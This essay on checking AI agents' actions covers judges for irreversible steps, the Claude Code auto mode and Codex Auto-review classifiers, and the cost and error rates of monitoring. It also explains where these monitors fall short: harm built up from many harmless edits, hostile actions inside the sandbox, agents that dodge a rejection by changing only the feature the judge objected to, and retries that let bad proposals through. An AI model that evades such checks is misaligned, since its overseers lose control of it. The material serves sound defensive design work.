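Suppose an irreversible mistake does as much harm as losing 1,000 steps of work. The action has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a check catches 90% of mistakes. Checking the action first prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000, or nine steps, and takes as much work as half a step. The check is therefore worthwhile, even though under the interval formula the judge would wait until the end of the block. The right rule for irreversible actions is the earlier one for deciding whether a judge is worth using, applied to each action separately.

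In practice, before an action that it can't undo, the system should:

1. Hold the action, however recently the judge last checked.
2. Check any unchecked work that the action depends on. A correct command to send a report does harm if the report is wrong.
3. Check the exact action, including its target, and run it without changes.

A builder can often avoid the problem by making the action reversible. The agent can move files to a recycle bin, save an email as a draft or take a backup before it changes a database. The interval formula then applies again, as long as the backup exists and nobody has acted on the result. The agent can also leave irreversible actions until the end, so that one careful check covers all the work that led to them.

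To check only dangerous actions, the harness needs a way to identify them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes software that would pick out the dangerous parts of a long plan, such as chains of file deletions or payments, and verify only those. The survey lists this as a direction for research, so for now builders mostly rely on fixed lists of risky actions.

### Where auto mode and Auto-review check

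Claude Code's auto mode exempts tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, from review by its classifier. It also exempts edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the creation of subagents.

Users can add rules that let particular commands skip the classifier. When auto mode starts, Claude Code drops the rules it recognises as too broad, such as one that allows every Python command, since a Python script can do almost anything. It keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

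The classifier can refuse a task that the main agent tries to hand to a subagent. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads everything it did, because hostile text could have hijacked the subagent partway through. If this second check finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results. The subagent's actions have already run, though each went through the usual checks.

Codex's Auto-review checks actions at the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's documentation, it reviews commands that need extra permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the folders Codex may write to, some calls to outside tools, and visits to new websites in the browser. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, it reviewed only 720 of 10,000 actions because the sandbox already allowed the rest.

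| Action | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Not checked | Not checked |
| Edit a project file | Not checked | Not checked |
| Delete a project folder with a shell command | Checked | Not checked if the sandbox allows it |
| Contact an outside website | Checked | Checked if the sandbox blocks it |
| Edit a file outside the project | Checked | Checked |

The third row matters for deleting the `output` folder, which contains the user's only copy of `results.csv`. Auto mode would send the deletion to its classifier. With Auto-review, Codex could delete the folder without review if it is in the area where Codex may write. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer but not the files Codex may write to. Auto mode has a smaller gap of the same kind because it doesn't check edits to project files, and version control can't restore a file that nobody added to it.

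Trębacz and colleagues report that with Auto-review's gate, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve each request themselves. But the gate only works if the sandbox boundary is in the right place. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox, so those commands also skipped the reviewer. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to make small, specific changes to the boundary, such as adding one more writable folder.

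### Harm built from harmless steps

Both systems evaluate one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a slow set of tests. The agent removes a test that seems redundant, then shortens another, and after 20 such edits nothing tests the payment code any more. Neither system checks edits inside the project, but even a judge that saw every edit might approve them all, because each one looks reasonable.

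Someone who compared the final tests with the original ones would notice the problem quickly. A builder should therefore add a check on the accumulated change at the last point before other people depend on it. For code, that point is usually when the agent asks to merge its work into the shared version. For payments, the check might be a limit on the day's total as well as on each transfer.

Giving the judge the agent's earlier actions also helps. Auto mode's classifier receives previous tool calls, so when the agent tries to upload a file, the classifier can detect that the agent filled it with customer records ten steps earlier. But it can do this only if one of the steps is sent to it for review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

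Test scores can hide how late a reviewer rejects an action. OpenAI's Auto-review scored 96.1% on one set of recorded runs, where OpenAI counted it as successful if it would have rejected any action in the run. A rejection near the end would count as much as one at the start, even if most of the damage had already happened.

### Checking the process or the outcome

An outcome check covers only the final result, while a process check covers each step. An outcome check can accept faulty work that happens to produce a correct result. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails on almost any other fraction.

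Strong models occasionally reach a correct final answer after a wrong step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra solve 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems in which later problems depended on earlier answers. When the model solved each chain in one call, it got 65 final answers right, but only 64 chains were right throughout. When it worked step by step with the full history in view, it got 67 final answers right, and 65 chains were right throughout. So at least one chain in the first run and two in the second had a correct final answer despite an earlier mistake.

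Astra got all 70 chains completely right when it was given only the information each problem needed and a model judge checked every step. Some of the improvement may have come from the shorter prompts rather than the judge, and five extra correct answers out of 70 is a small difference.

Some tasks need checks along the way because the process matters as well as the result. If a company requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying a refund, an agent that pays the right person without confirming still breaks the rule. *interwhen* (2026) argues that verifying only the final output is not enough in high-stakes work. It describes a system that turns written rules into checking programs, which run alongside the model's reasoning so that the model doesn't have to stop and wait for each check.

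Most research on this question concerns training, where step-by-step labels are expensive. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions, then trained a process reward model, a judge that scores each step, to predict the marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this improved performance by about 8% compared with training the judge on final answers.

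Labeling costs more for process training than for outcome training because there are more labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reaches a verdict on regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. An expert would have to label all 12 steps for process training but only the verdict for outcome training.

### When step labels are worth paying for

Theoretical work suggests that outcome labels contain more information about individual steps than they seem to. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) start with many complete runs, each with only a total score. They try to score each possible step so that the step scores in every run add up to the run's total. This works because the same steps occur in many runs. If runs that include a particular step tend to score worse than otherwise similar runs, that step is probably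 at fault.

They prove that the error in evaluating a new way of doing the task is at most proportional to

*H*^(3/2) × √(*C*/*N*)

Here *H* is the number of steps and *N* is the number of recorded runs. *C* measures coverage, and is large if the new approach often takes steps that are rare in the recorded runs. The formula leaves out a term for the number of scoring rules the method has to choose between.

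Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than process labels, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the length of the task. Those factors can be large. To keep the same bound on a task ten times as long, the developer would need 1,000 times as many runs, though this is an upper limit and the real requirement may be much lower.

The result also depends on having records that cover the relevant steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome and per-step feedback can be exponential when a learner has to collect its own experience. Step labels therefore seem most valuable when an agent is exploring a task with few good records.

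Recent experiments support parts of both results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge trained only on whether whole solutions were right also became a strong judge of individual steps, which earlier methods using outcome labels often failed to achieve. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with step rewards reached 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, outperforming the same kind of agent trained only on outcomes. The outcome-trained agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as its attempts became less varied.

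Step judges can be unreliable. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tested them on agents that use software tools, and many reached only about 55% accuracy or less. Judges trained on tool use did much better than those trained on mathematics or web browsing, which did not transfer well. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a step judge can give a wrong solution high scores if each step reads smoothly. Its method therefore uses the final answer as the main reward, and among wrong solutions rewards only those whose steps score better than average.

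Whether to check each of a deployed agent's steps or only the outcome depends mostly on whether a good test of the outcome exists and whether the agent can redo the work. If a program compiles and passes thorough tests, checking every edit adds little. If the outcome is hard to test, or a step has irreversible effects, the builder needs to check steps during the task, using a judge that has been tested on that kind of step.

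### A million steps decided by vote

A system can also check every step without a judge by having a model do each step several times and taking a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

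The system worked as follows:

1. A new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model had become confused.
3. It kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. The winning position then went into the prompt for the next move.

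The system made all the moves without an error. To see why voting helps so much, let *a* be the probability that a single vote is right and *d* the lead that an answer needs to win. If there is only one competing wrong answer and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *a*)/*a*)^*d*)

Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong. With a single vote per move, a million-move solution would almost certainly fail. A required lead of two gives a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. For a task of *s* steps, the expected cost is about

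*c* × *s* × *d* / (*u* × (2*a* − 1))

where *c* is the cost of one answer and *u* is the share of answers that the system doesn't discard. In this example, that comes to about three usable answers per move. Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. A task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of four for about the same chance of success.

Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote. Two answers count as the same only if every move matches, and each extra move makes a match less likely. It is therefore best to vote on one move at a time.

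The votes were not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues included very long answers in the count, the first two answers on a move were both wrong much more often than chance would explain. Discarding badly formatted answers made this less common. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

Generating three answers per step adds about 200% overhead, compared with 14% for a reliable check every seven steps. Voting therefore makes sense mainly when no such check is available, and it also requires an unusual kind of task. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy, each move had one right answer, and a short description of the disks contained all the information the model needed. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could have solved the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan rather than devise one.

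Voting is harder to apply to most agent work. Two correct bug fixes will rarely match word for word, so the system would need another model to decide whether they are equivalent, and that model is a judge that makes its own errors. Voting also can't correct a misunderstanding that most copies of the model share. If most copies take "clean up old branches" to include remote branches, the majority vote will be to delete those too.

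## Calculating and reducing the cost of a check at every step

The rule for deciding whether a judge is worth using has a single number for the cost of a check, *c*, and another for the cost of a false block, *B*. To lower these costs, a builder has to know what they consist of.

Model providers charge by the token, at one price for text a model reads and a higher price for text it writes. The agent also has to wait for the verdict. The cost of a check is therefore

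*c* = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price + delay × value of the time

A rejection adds the cost of a revised proposal and a second check. If the judge was right to reject, this is part of the cost of avoiding harm. Otherwise, it counts toward *B*, along with the cost of any finished work that the system throws away.

### Reading the same record 200 times

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each one adds 500 tokens to the record. A judge that rereads the whole record at every step reads 500 tokens at the first check, 1,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. The total is

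500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 200 × 201 / 2

or about 10 million tokens, although the record is only 100,000 tokens long. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 400-step run would take about 40 million.

A judge that reads only the latest 20 steps reads at most 10,000 tokens at once. Its total reading grows roughly linearly, from about 1.9 million tokens over 200 steps to 3.9 million over 400. But a step the judge needs to know about, such as the one that filled a file with customer records, may no longer be among the latest 20.

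Caching lowers the price of repeated text without reducing the amount. The provider stores the results of processing a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing* page in November 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Storing text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reusing it costs 10 cents per million. Without caching, reading about 10 million tokens would cost $20.10. With caching, storing each step once costs 25 cents in total, and reusing the stored text costs about $1.

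Caching works badly with a moving window. Anthropic applies the discount to a prefix, an unbroken stretch from the start of the prompt. A window that drops its oldest step before every check begins with different text each time, so Anthropic charges full price for everything in it. Reading 1.9 million tokens that way costs $3.81, about three times as much as rereading the whole cached record. The window is cheaper only in runs longer than about 740 steps. A better design would let the record grow to 40 steps and then drop the oldest 20 together. The beginning would stay the same for 20 checks at a time, and the cost would fall to about 72 cents.

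The five minutes start again whenever the judge reuses the text. If the agent waits longer than that for a program to compile, the next check has to store the whole record again. Late in the run, this costs about 25 cents instead of one cent. Storing text for an hour avoids most such lapses but costs $4 per million tokens. For its GPT-6 Sol model, OpenAI charges the same as Anthropic for new input and output but 20 cents per million tokens for cached input, so reading the same record would cost $2.24, before any surcharge for long prompts.

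### One worked total

Suppose Sonnet 5.5 checks all 200 steps with caching, and each check takes three seconds and produces 300 tokens of reasoning. These amounts are invented, and the table leaves out the judge's fixed instructions.

| Part of the check | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing each step once | 100,000 tokens | $0.25 |
| Rereading stored steps | 9.95 million tokens | $1.00 |
| Writing reasons and verdicts | 60,000 tokens | $0.60 |
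| All tokens | | $1.85 |
| Waiting | 10 minutes | Depends on who is waiting |

The tokens for each check cost a little under one cent, close to the figure assumed when the decision rule first appeared. Waiting may cost much more. Ten minutes of waiting costs $10 if a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour watches the agent work, though the delay may cost nothing if the agent runs overnight.

If the judge replaces a person's approval, its delay also has to be compared with the wait for that person. Anthropic reports that in companies that adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes for review. The judge may not account for the whole difference, because the people who switched auto mode on may have been the heaviest users.

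False blocks add very little to the length of a run when the agent can carry on after them, as it can in auto mode. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 checks has 0.8 false blocks on average and takes about 201 steps. If each false block forced the agent to start again, the run would take 307 steps on average.

### The verifier tax

Measured overheads can be much larger than in this example, especially when the agent's own work is short. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured them in *The Verifier Tax* using TauBench, a test where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, and it must follow rules, such as confirming who the customer is before changing a booking. A task succeeds if the database ends in the right state, and the paper counts the success as safe only if the agent broke no rules.

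They compared three designs:

- Tool-Calling: one model call chooses each action, and the system carries it out immediately.
- Triad: a planner decides what to do next, an actor writes the action, and a verifier approves or rejects it.
- Triad-Safety: the same three roles, but the verifier's instructions also contain the company's rules.

The tests covered each design with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each combination of design and model ran every task three times, for a total of 2,970 conversations. The table compares Triad-Safety with the design that has no verifier.

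| Model and domain | Tokens per conversation | Increase | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 32,500 → 90,100 | 2.8 times | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 32,100 → 83,300 | 2.6 times | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 58,300 → 128,700 | 2.2 times | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 52,900 → 107,700 | 2.0 times | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

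Across both designs with a verifier, tokens rose 2.0 to 2.8 times and model calls 1.6 to 2.2 times. Tokens rose faster because the plans and verdicts stayed in the record that later calls had to process. Some conversations used far more tokens than average. With GLM-4-9B and Triad on airline tasks, the average was about 130,000 tokens, but one conversation in 20 used 355,000 or more. Part of the overall increase comes from the planner, since no design had a verifier without one.

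The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, yet safe success stayed below 5% in all but one of the 12 combinations. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved invented identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted the lookup. The verifier in the other designs might also have approved it, because its instructions were to always approve tools that search for a customer's identity. This may explain why so few successes were free of violations despite the high interception rate.

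Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that has not already appeared in the session. They did not test this check, but it would use no tokens and cover the most common fault.

Agents also rarely completed a task after a rejection. Their success rate ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to almost zero on retail tasks, though one of the retail figures comes from only three rejections. These rates are low partly because the models failed most tasks anyway. Across all conversations with a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of those with no rejection or tool error, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both rejections and tool errors.

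Allowing more retries would not have helped much. In over 95% of cases, a first rejection was not followed immediately by a second. In the 28 conversations where the agent failed three times in a row, the verifier rejected it for the same reason each time.

The experiment does not test an independent judge with binding verdicts, because the same model played every role and the system carried out the last proposal after three rejections. Carrying out rejected proposals mattered little, since counting those 28 conversations as failures would have changed only one result. The more serious limitations are the size of both models and the use of the same model in every role, which probably gave the verifier many of the actor's blind spots. The token counts still show how many tokens an extra planner and verifier can use, but a builder with a stronger agent should not expect the same recovery rates.

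### Auto mode's two-stage check

Auto mode reduces how much the judge writes. A fast filter reads the transcript and, without reasoning first, returns one token that means block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model rereads the transcript, reasons about it and gives the final verdict. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second reading comes almost entirely from the cache.

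Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the whole check.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real cases of overstepping | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged and can release them, so it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. In this test it released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and 11% of the dangerous ones. The 11% figure is uncertain because the rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six cases.

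Every action incurs the cost of the filter, *c*₁. If the filter flags a share *f* of actions, that share also incurs the cost of reasoning, *c*₂. The expected cost per action is

*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Nearly all ordinary actions are harmless, so *f* is close to the filter's false-block rate of 8.5%. If the filter uses 1 unit of compute per action and reasoning uses 10, the average is 1 + 0.085 × 10, or 1.85 units, compared with 10 for reasoning about every action. The saving shrinks as the filter flags more actions. If it flagged half of them, the average would be 6 units, and if it flagged more than 90%, the builder would do better to drop it.

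With caching, the price ratio between the stages can be much smaller than ten to one, because both have to read the record. In the 200-step example, the two-stage check would cost about $1.38 in tokens, a quarter less than reasoning at every step. It would cut waiting time by more, from 10 minutes to about two and a half if the filter takes half a second.

Two models cannot share cached text, which can cancel the savings from using a smaller model as the filter. Suppose Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, filters the same 200 steps and flags 17 of them. Haiku's reading costs 11 cents. If Sonnet has to read each flagged record without cached text, the total rises to about $1.87, more than using Sonnet for both stages. If the flagged steps come close enough together for Sonnet to reuse its own cached text, the total is about 50 cents. The better design therefore depends on how often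 the filter flags a step.

A builder also has to decide whether the lower false-block rate is worth the extra misses. Suppose one action in a hundred is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the reasoning stage prevents about 802 false blocks and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. Leaving aside its running cost, the stage is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 77 times as much harm as a false block. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 780 times. For actions where a miss would be far worse than that, such as deleting a production database, the harness could treat the filter's flag as final.

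Auto mode would be hard to use if the filter alone decided every check. A run with 200 checks would have about 17 false blocks. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of 200-check runs would reach the limit of 20 through false blocks alone.

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens, and said it planned to do the same for enterprise and API customers. It says the check adds a small number of tokens per tool call but gives no figure. Subscribers no longer have a financial reason to turn the check off. Because Anthropic now both bears the cost and decides how thorough the check is, outsiders have more reason to watch the check's error rates.

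### What more checking buys

Developers can instead spend more on each step in the hope of finishing more tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose several actions at each step and a judge pick the best one.

| Candidates per step | TauBench success | Terminal-Bench success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 51.4% |
| 9 | 55.7% | 54.3% |

On TauBench, the first two extra candidates added 5.3 percentage points, and the next six added only 1.7. Returns diminished less on Terminal-Bench. With nine candidates, the proposer writes about nine times as much, and the judge's work is added to that. A judge that ranks actions still needs a gate beside it, in case all nine are harmful.

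Comparing every pair among nine candidates takes 36 judgements. To reduce this number, Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two others, then compare every candidate only with the few that did best. They tested the method on 20 complete attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Picking an attempt at random succeeded 52.6% of the time. A short tournament with 2,570 comparisons raised this to 65.8%. A full tournament used about five times as many comparisons (13,111) and raised it a further 1.6 points, to 67.4%.

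Some improvements require almost no extra computation. A judge that gives scores from 1 to 20 normally returns its single most likely score. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. In their comparisons of agents' attempts, an ordinary judge produced a tie 27% of the time, while averaging produced no ties. One judgement with averaging was about as accurate as 16 ordinary judgements combined. But some providers, including those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, do not reveal these probabilities.

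Repeating the same judgement was a poor use of extra compute. Sixteen repeats raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Most of the gain came early because the judge tended to make the same mistakes on hard cases. In a separate test, the judge asked three different questions, which were whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right form and whether the logs showed errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%, slightly better than the sixteen repeats.

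### Smaller judges and batches

Using a smaller model as the judge cuts the price most. At Anthropic's list prices, Haiku 5.5 could do the single-stage check of 200 steps for about 14 cents, compared with $1.85 for Sonnet 5.5. The price per token is five times as high for prompts over 100,000 tokens, a length this record would reach just after step 200.

A small drop in recall can easily outweigh that saving of $1.71. In the earlier example, one command in a thousand was bad and did $500 of damage. Over 200 commands, the expected damage without a judge is $100, so each percentage point of recall is worth $1. If the smaller judge's recall is just two points lower, it adds $2 of expected damage, which is more than it saves.

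Small judges can differ by far more than two points. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) compared several models as judges of legal work. LangChain, a vendor of tools for monitoring agents, ran the test with Harvey, which sells AI for lawyers. An agent did 40 legal tasks, and the judges decided whether its work met 2,348 separate requirements. The test compared their decisions with those of Claude Opus 4.7, which judged one requirement at a time, so the results show agreement with Opus rather than with lawyers.

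| Judge | Wrongly passed, one requirement per call | Wrongly passed, all of a task's requirements in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Haiku 4.5 passed nearly half of the requirements that Opus had marked as failed, which makes it far too permissive for this job. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also very cheap but much stricter, so a cheap judge is not necessarily lenient. Haiku 5.5 is newer than Haiku 4.5, and its error rate could be quite different. Opus is not a perfect standard, since GPT-5.5 agreed with it on only 95.7% of requirements.

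Trivedy and colleagues also tried to make DeepSeek stricter by instructing it to break each requirement into a checklist and to be cautious when the evidence was unclear. The share it wrongly passed fell from 10.7% to 9.5%. They wrote the new instructions after studying DeepSeek's mistakes in the same test, so the gain on new cases may be smaller.

Batching, or putting all of a task's requirements into one call, made judging about ten times cheaper with the same model because the model read the agent's work only once. Caching would capture some of that saving without combining the questions. Every model agreed with the reference less often in batches, but DeepSeek became more lenient while Haiku became less lenient. A builder therefore has to measure misses again after batching, even if the judge is the same.

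An agent's harness can batch consecutive steps in the same way, but only where a delayed check is safe, as in work that the agent can redo. This differs from providers' batch services, such as Anthropic's, which halves prices for requests that it can process later. That service suits a nightly review of yesterday's actions, but not a gate, because the agent would be waiting for the answer.

### Starting before the verdict arrives

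A system can also avoid the delay by running the check alongside the action. If a test suite takes a minute to run and the judge needs three seconds, starting both together removes the wait. The judge still uses as many tokens, and the system wastes some work whenever the judge rejects the action, though this waste is small at a rejection rate of around 1%.

A bad action may already have begun when the verdict arrives, so this method suits actions in a disposable copy of the environment, where the harness can discard the result. The harness still has to wait for the verdict before starting an irreversible action.

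Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, use such copies to let a small model work ahead of a large one. In their system:

1. A small draft model proposes the next two or three actions, and the system runs any tools they need in a copy of the environment.
2. The large model works out what it would have done at each of those points, all at the same time.
3. The system keeps the drafted actions up to the first one that differs from the large model's choice. At that point it uses the large model's action instead and discards the rest.

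The draft model had only 0.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the large models. Before training, it predicted the large model's action 2% to 25% of the time, depending on the benchmark. After training on records of the large model's actions, it did so 64% to 75% of the time. Whole tasks ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. On the benchmarks with real tool use, the number of successful tasks rose in eight comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in three, never changing by more than three tasks.

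When tools take little time, the speed-up is approximately

steps kept per round / (time for the large model + time for drafting)

with both times measured in ordinary steps of the large model. Suppose a round keeps two steps, the slowest of the large model's parallel calls takes 1.1 times as long as an ordinary step, and drafting takes 0.17. The system then runs 2 / 1.27, or about 1.6 times as fast. A more accurate draft model can be worse if it is slower. On two planning benchmarks, a draft model with 4 billion parameters kept 9% to 10% more steps per round than the smallest one, but each round took 12% longer.

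LEAP reduces waiting time but not computation, because the large model still generates every action the system keeps and some it throws away. The draft model also needs training for each kind of work. A draft model trained on the first planning benchmark matched the large model only about 30% of the time on the second.

Xu and colleagues call the large model's role verification, but it only tests whether two models chose the same action. If the large model would have deleted the wrong branches, LEAP will delete them too, perhaps sooner. A builder who uses LEAP still needs a separate judge to approve or reject each action before it leaves the copy and takes effect.

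## Acting on a verdict and measuring the judge's errors

A judge's assessment of a proposal is often uncertain, but a gate can only allow or block it. The builder has to decide how much suspicion is enough to block a proposal, what the agent should do after a rejection, and how to measure how often the verdicts are wrong.

### Setting the threshold

OpenAI's formula for the value of a code review comment also gives the threshold above which a comment is worth showing:

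P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

In the earlier example, with 5 minutes for checking and 10 for a false alarm, a comment that could save 30 minutes had a threshold of 37.5%. If the fault would cause an outage that takes 40 hours to repair, the threshold falls to 0.6%. If the fault is a typo that would waste 4 minutes later, the comment isn't worth showing even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes 5. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a private research notebook, and they let each project set how much the reviewer reports.

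The calculation for a gate is similar. Let *p* be the probability that this particular proposal is bad, *L* the loss if it runs and *B* the cost of a false block. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If a bad command does $500 of damage and a false block costs $2, the gate should block any command with more than a 0.4% chance of being bad. For a file edit that would cost $5 to fix, the threshold is 29%.

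Few judges give probabilities accurate enough to use this way. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of coding sessions from 1 to 10. Apollo had inserted failures into the sessions, such as exposed credentials and unwanted deletions. Some models were consistently harsher than others, so a cut-off of 7 might be sensible with one judge and far too lenient with another. A builder should try several cut-offs on proposals with known answers and compare the misses and false blocks at each.

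The comparison should cover the extra faults each change to the judge catches and the extra false blocks it causes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an automated code auditor that read each piece of code eight times and blocked it if any reading found a serious fault. Telling the auditor to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover raised its recall on one set of faulty code from 30% to 60.9%, but also raised its false-block rate by 20.7 percentage points. If one code change in ten is faulty, the instruction is worthwhile when a missed fault does more than about six times as much harm as a false block. If one in a thousand is faulty, that threshold rises to about 670 times.

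### When bad actions are rare

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one in six blocks is right at auto mode's published error rates. A judge like that can still be worth having. Over 100,000 actions, at the costs above, its 83 correct blocks would prevent $41,500 of damage and its 400 false ones would waste $800. But a user who looks into a few blocks will probably find that the judge was wrong each time, and may switch it off. A false block that leads to this costs much more than $2. Trębacz and colleagues say defences often fail because they are so impractical that people choose not to use them.

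False blocks are also hard to avoid in long runs. If the judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 500 checked actions has an 87% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). The harness therefore has to handle rejections as a normal part of the work.

Counting rejections doesn't show how useful they are. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with just 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of a denial even if the agent does nothing wrong.

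### What to tell the agent after a rejection

Both products return the judge's reason to the agent with an instruction. According to OpenAI, the instruction in Codex forbids the agent from pursuing the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Auto mode gives a similar instruction. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials, a far higher recovery rate than the small models had in *The Verifier Tax*.

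*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how giving a specific reason for a rejection can help the agent. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the judge a short report of its effects. In one test, the user asked for a database migration, but the agent's command would also have deleted three tables. The judge saw the database shrink from 32 to 20 kilobytes and rejected the command because it would lose data that had no backup. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script.

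YoloFS is a system that shows the agent what a command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In tests inside Claude Code, the agent safely completed 40.2% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 22.5% with YoloFS. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 YoloFS runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

The agent also learns from a reason what the judge objected to, and may change only that. If the judge objects that a command deletes a folder by force, the agent might move the folder to a temporary directory that the computer empties overnight. The agent may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because its training rewards finishing the task.

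Retries give a bad proposal more chances to get through. If a judge misses 17% of bad proposals and each rewording gets an independent verdict, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Verdicts on similar proposals will usually agree, which lowers that figure, but feedback that helps the proposer get past the judge could raise it.

Instructions against workarounds help only if the agent follows them. A builder can reduce the risk of workarounds by having the judge describe the harm or the missing permission, such as "the user has not agreed to lose these files", without saying which feature of the command led to the refusal. The judge should also see earlier refused attempts so that it can recognise a new command with the same effect.

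People who handle escalated cases shouldn't give the judge's reasons too much weight either. In their multilingual test of judges, Mikhailov and colleagues found that models could write reasons that fully supported their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts. Asking for reasons also did not consistently bring the verdicts closer to human preferences.

### When to stop retrying

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code asks the user to review an action when auto mode reaches three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total keeps growing until it reaches its limit. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action.

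Codex also stops after three denials in a row, but its second limit is ten denials in the last 50 reviews. Both limits apply within a single turn, meaning the work that follows one message from the user. When Codex reaches either limit, it abandons the turn.

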